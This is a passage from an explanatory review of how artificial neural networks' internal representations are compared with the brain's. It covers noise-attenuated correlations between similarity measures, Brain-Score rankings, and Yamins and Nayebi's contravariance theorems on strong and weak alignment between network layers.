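observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2.

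Correlations also shrink when the models are too alike. If two measures correlate at 0.6 across a wide range of models, and the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation would fall to about 0.35 in a set of models with half the spread on one measure. Of the 42 models in the smaller group, 25 were versions of three networks. Ahlert and colleagues did not estimate how much noise or limited variety lowered the correlations, so the true correlations could be considerably higher than 0.198.

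Low correlations also make an overall ranking hard to interpret. Brain-Score averages a model's neural and behavioural scores, but the behavioural scores varied much more and accounted for most of the differences in the total. The two models with the highest totals ranked only 71st and 75th on neural scores.

### Contravariance: why hard tasks might bring convergence

Cao and Yamins argue that two systems that solve the same task are more likely to be similar inside if the task is hard, because fewer systems can solve a hard task than an easy one with the same limited resources. They call this the contravariance principle, because the range of solutions shrinks as the demands grow.

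*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the principle into a set of theorems and distinguishes two kinds of match between layers. In weak alignment, a linear transformation plus a constant converts one network's activations into the other's. In strong alignment, individual units correspond one to one, apart from differences in scale.

The theorems depend on the non-linear step that the two-layer example left out. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose three images give a pair of units the values (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). After ReLU these become (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which a readout can tell apart. If a 45-degree rotation comes before ReLU, the results are (0, 0), (1.41, 0) and (0, 0). The first and third images now have the same values, so no readout can separate them. A network with ReLU therefore can't rotate its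 activations as freely as a linear one can.

The first theorem states that if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after such a step, every unit whose non-linearity matters to the task must have a counterpart in the other network. For example, if every network of that design needs at least 80 of a layer's 100 units to solve the task, at least 80% of the units must have counterparts.

The second theorem extends this to whole networks. If two networks are weakly aligned at their final layer, they are strongly aligned at the earlier layers too. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering", because the match spreads backwards one layer at a time. It requires three main assumptions:

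- The final layers match on every image in the task, up to a linear transformation.
- Each layer is minimal, which roughly means that it has no redundant units.
- The weights are not among a set of exceptional values, which would have zero probability if training chose weights evenly from all the possibilities.

Real networks never match exactly, so there is also an approximate version. If a mismatch can grow by a factor of up to L as it passes back through each layer, the share of matching units k layers back is at least

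1 − e²L²ᵏ / [(1 − θ)²d]

Here e is the mismatch at the final layer, d is the number of units in the earlier layer, and θ is how closely two units must agree to count as a match. With e = 0.1, θ = 0.9, d = 1,000 and k = 5, at least 99.9% of the units must match if L is 1. If L is 2, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated L for real networks, so it isn't clear how much the theorem guarantees in practice.

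Braun and colleagues' results do not contradict these theorems. Their linear networks have no non-linear step, and their altered digit networks contain duplicated or useless units, which minimality rules out.

### How well contravariance fits the evidence

Some evidence supports the theory. Copies of a network trained from different random starting weights become similar, and the dimensions that many trained networks share are the ones most like the brain's. Yamins and Nayebi also cite a 2025 study of recurrent networks in which harder tasks made the networks' activity change over time in more similar ways, even though their weights became more different.

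Other findings fit less well with the idea that harder tasks bring networks closer to the brain. On several benchmarks, the match with inferior temporal (IT) cortex stopped improving as object recognition got better. Mehta and Bonner found that networks trained on eight broad categories had a more human-like representational geometry than networks trained on a thousand. Networks also often fail to recognise one another's metamers, so they are still insensitive to different changes in an image.

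These findings don't refute the theorems. A task with more labels may not need more units, and most metamers from late layers look nothing like the images in the task. The theorems also compare two solutions to the same task, and the ventral stream probably does more than label photographs. But if the tasks differ, success at labelling photographs doesn't guarantee convergence with the brain.

The assumption about the final layer is especially hard to meet because it concerns all the numbers in that layer for every image. A behavioural experiment usually records only one choice per image, and people's choices agree only moderately with those of most models. Minimality is also uncertain. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large networks probably use many of their units, since adding more tends to improve performance, and that brains may avoid redundancy to save energy. They suggest testing the claim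 about networks by removing units or retraining narrower networks.

Even strong alignment would not fully determine the geometry. The original and rescaled networks would count as strongly aligned because their units correspond apart from scale, but their distances differ. Duplicating units also changes distances. Yamins and Nayebi therefore draw on *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) to separate a core geometry, which the task determines, from a part that comes from rescaling and duplication. They show that the second part can dominate an ordinary RSA score unless researchers remove it.

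Yamins and Nayebi also suggest that the search for the right measure is "a bit moot", because on hard tasks a model that matches human vision on one measure should match it on the others. Ahlert and colleagues found low correlations between measures, which is a reason for caution, although noise and a narrow choice of models may have lowered them. If Yamins and Nayebi are right, convergence could also help explain why so many models tie for first place and why model recovery often picks the wrong one.

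Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts that, among networks that perform well, linear predictivity with a penalty should track behaviour better than RSA or CKA do. Bo and colleagues found the opposite, which Yamins and Nayebi attribute to the untrained and poorly performing networks in that study. Researchers could test the prediction with existing methods by repeating the comparison with only accurate networks.
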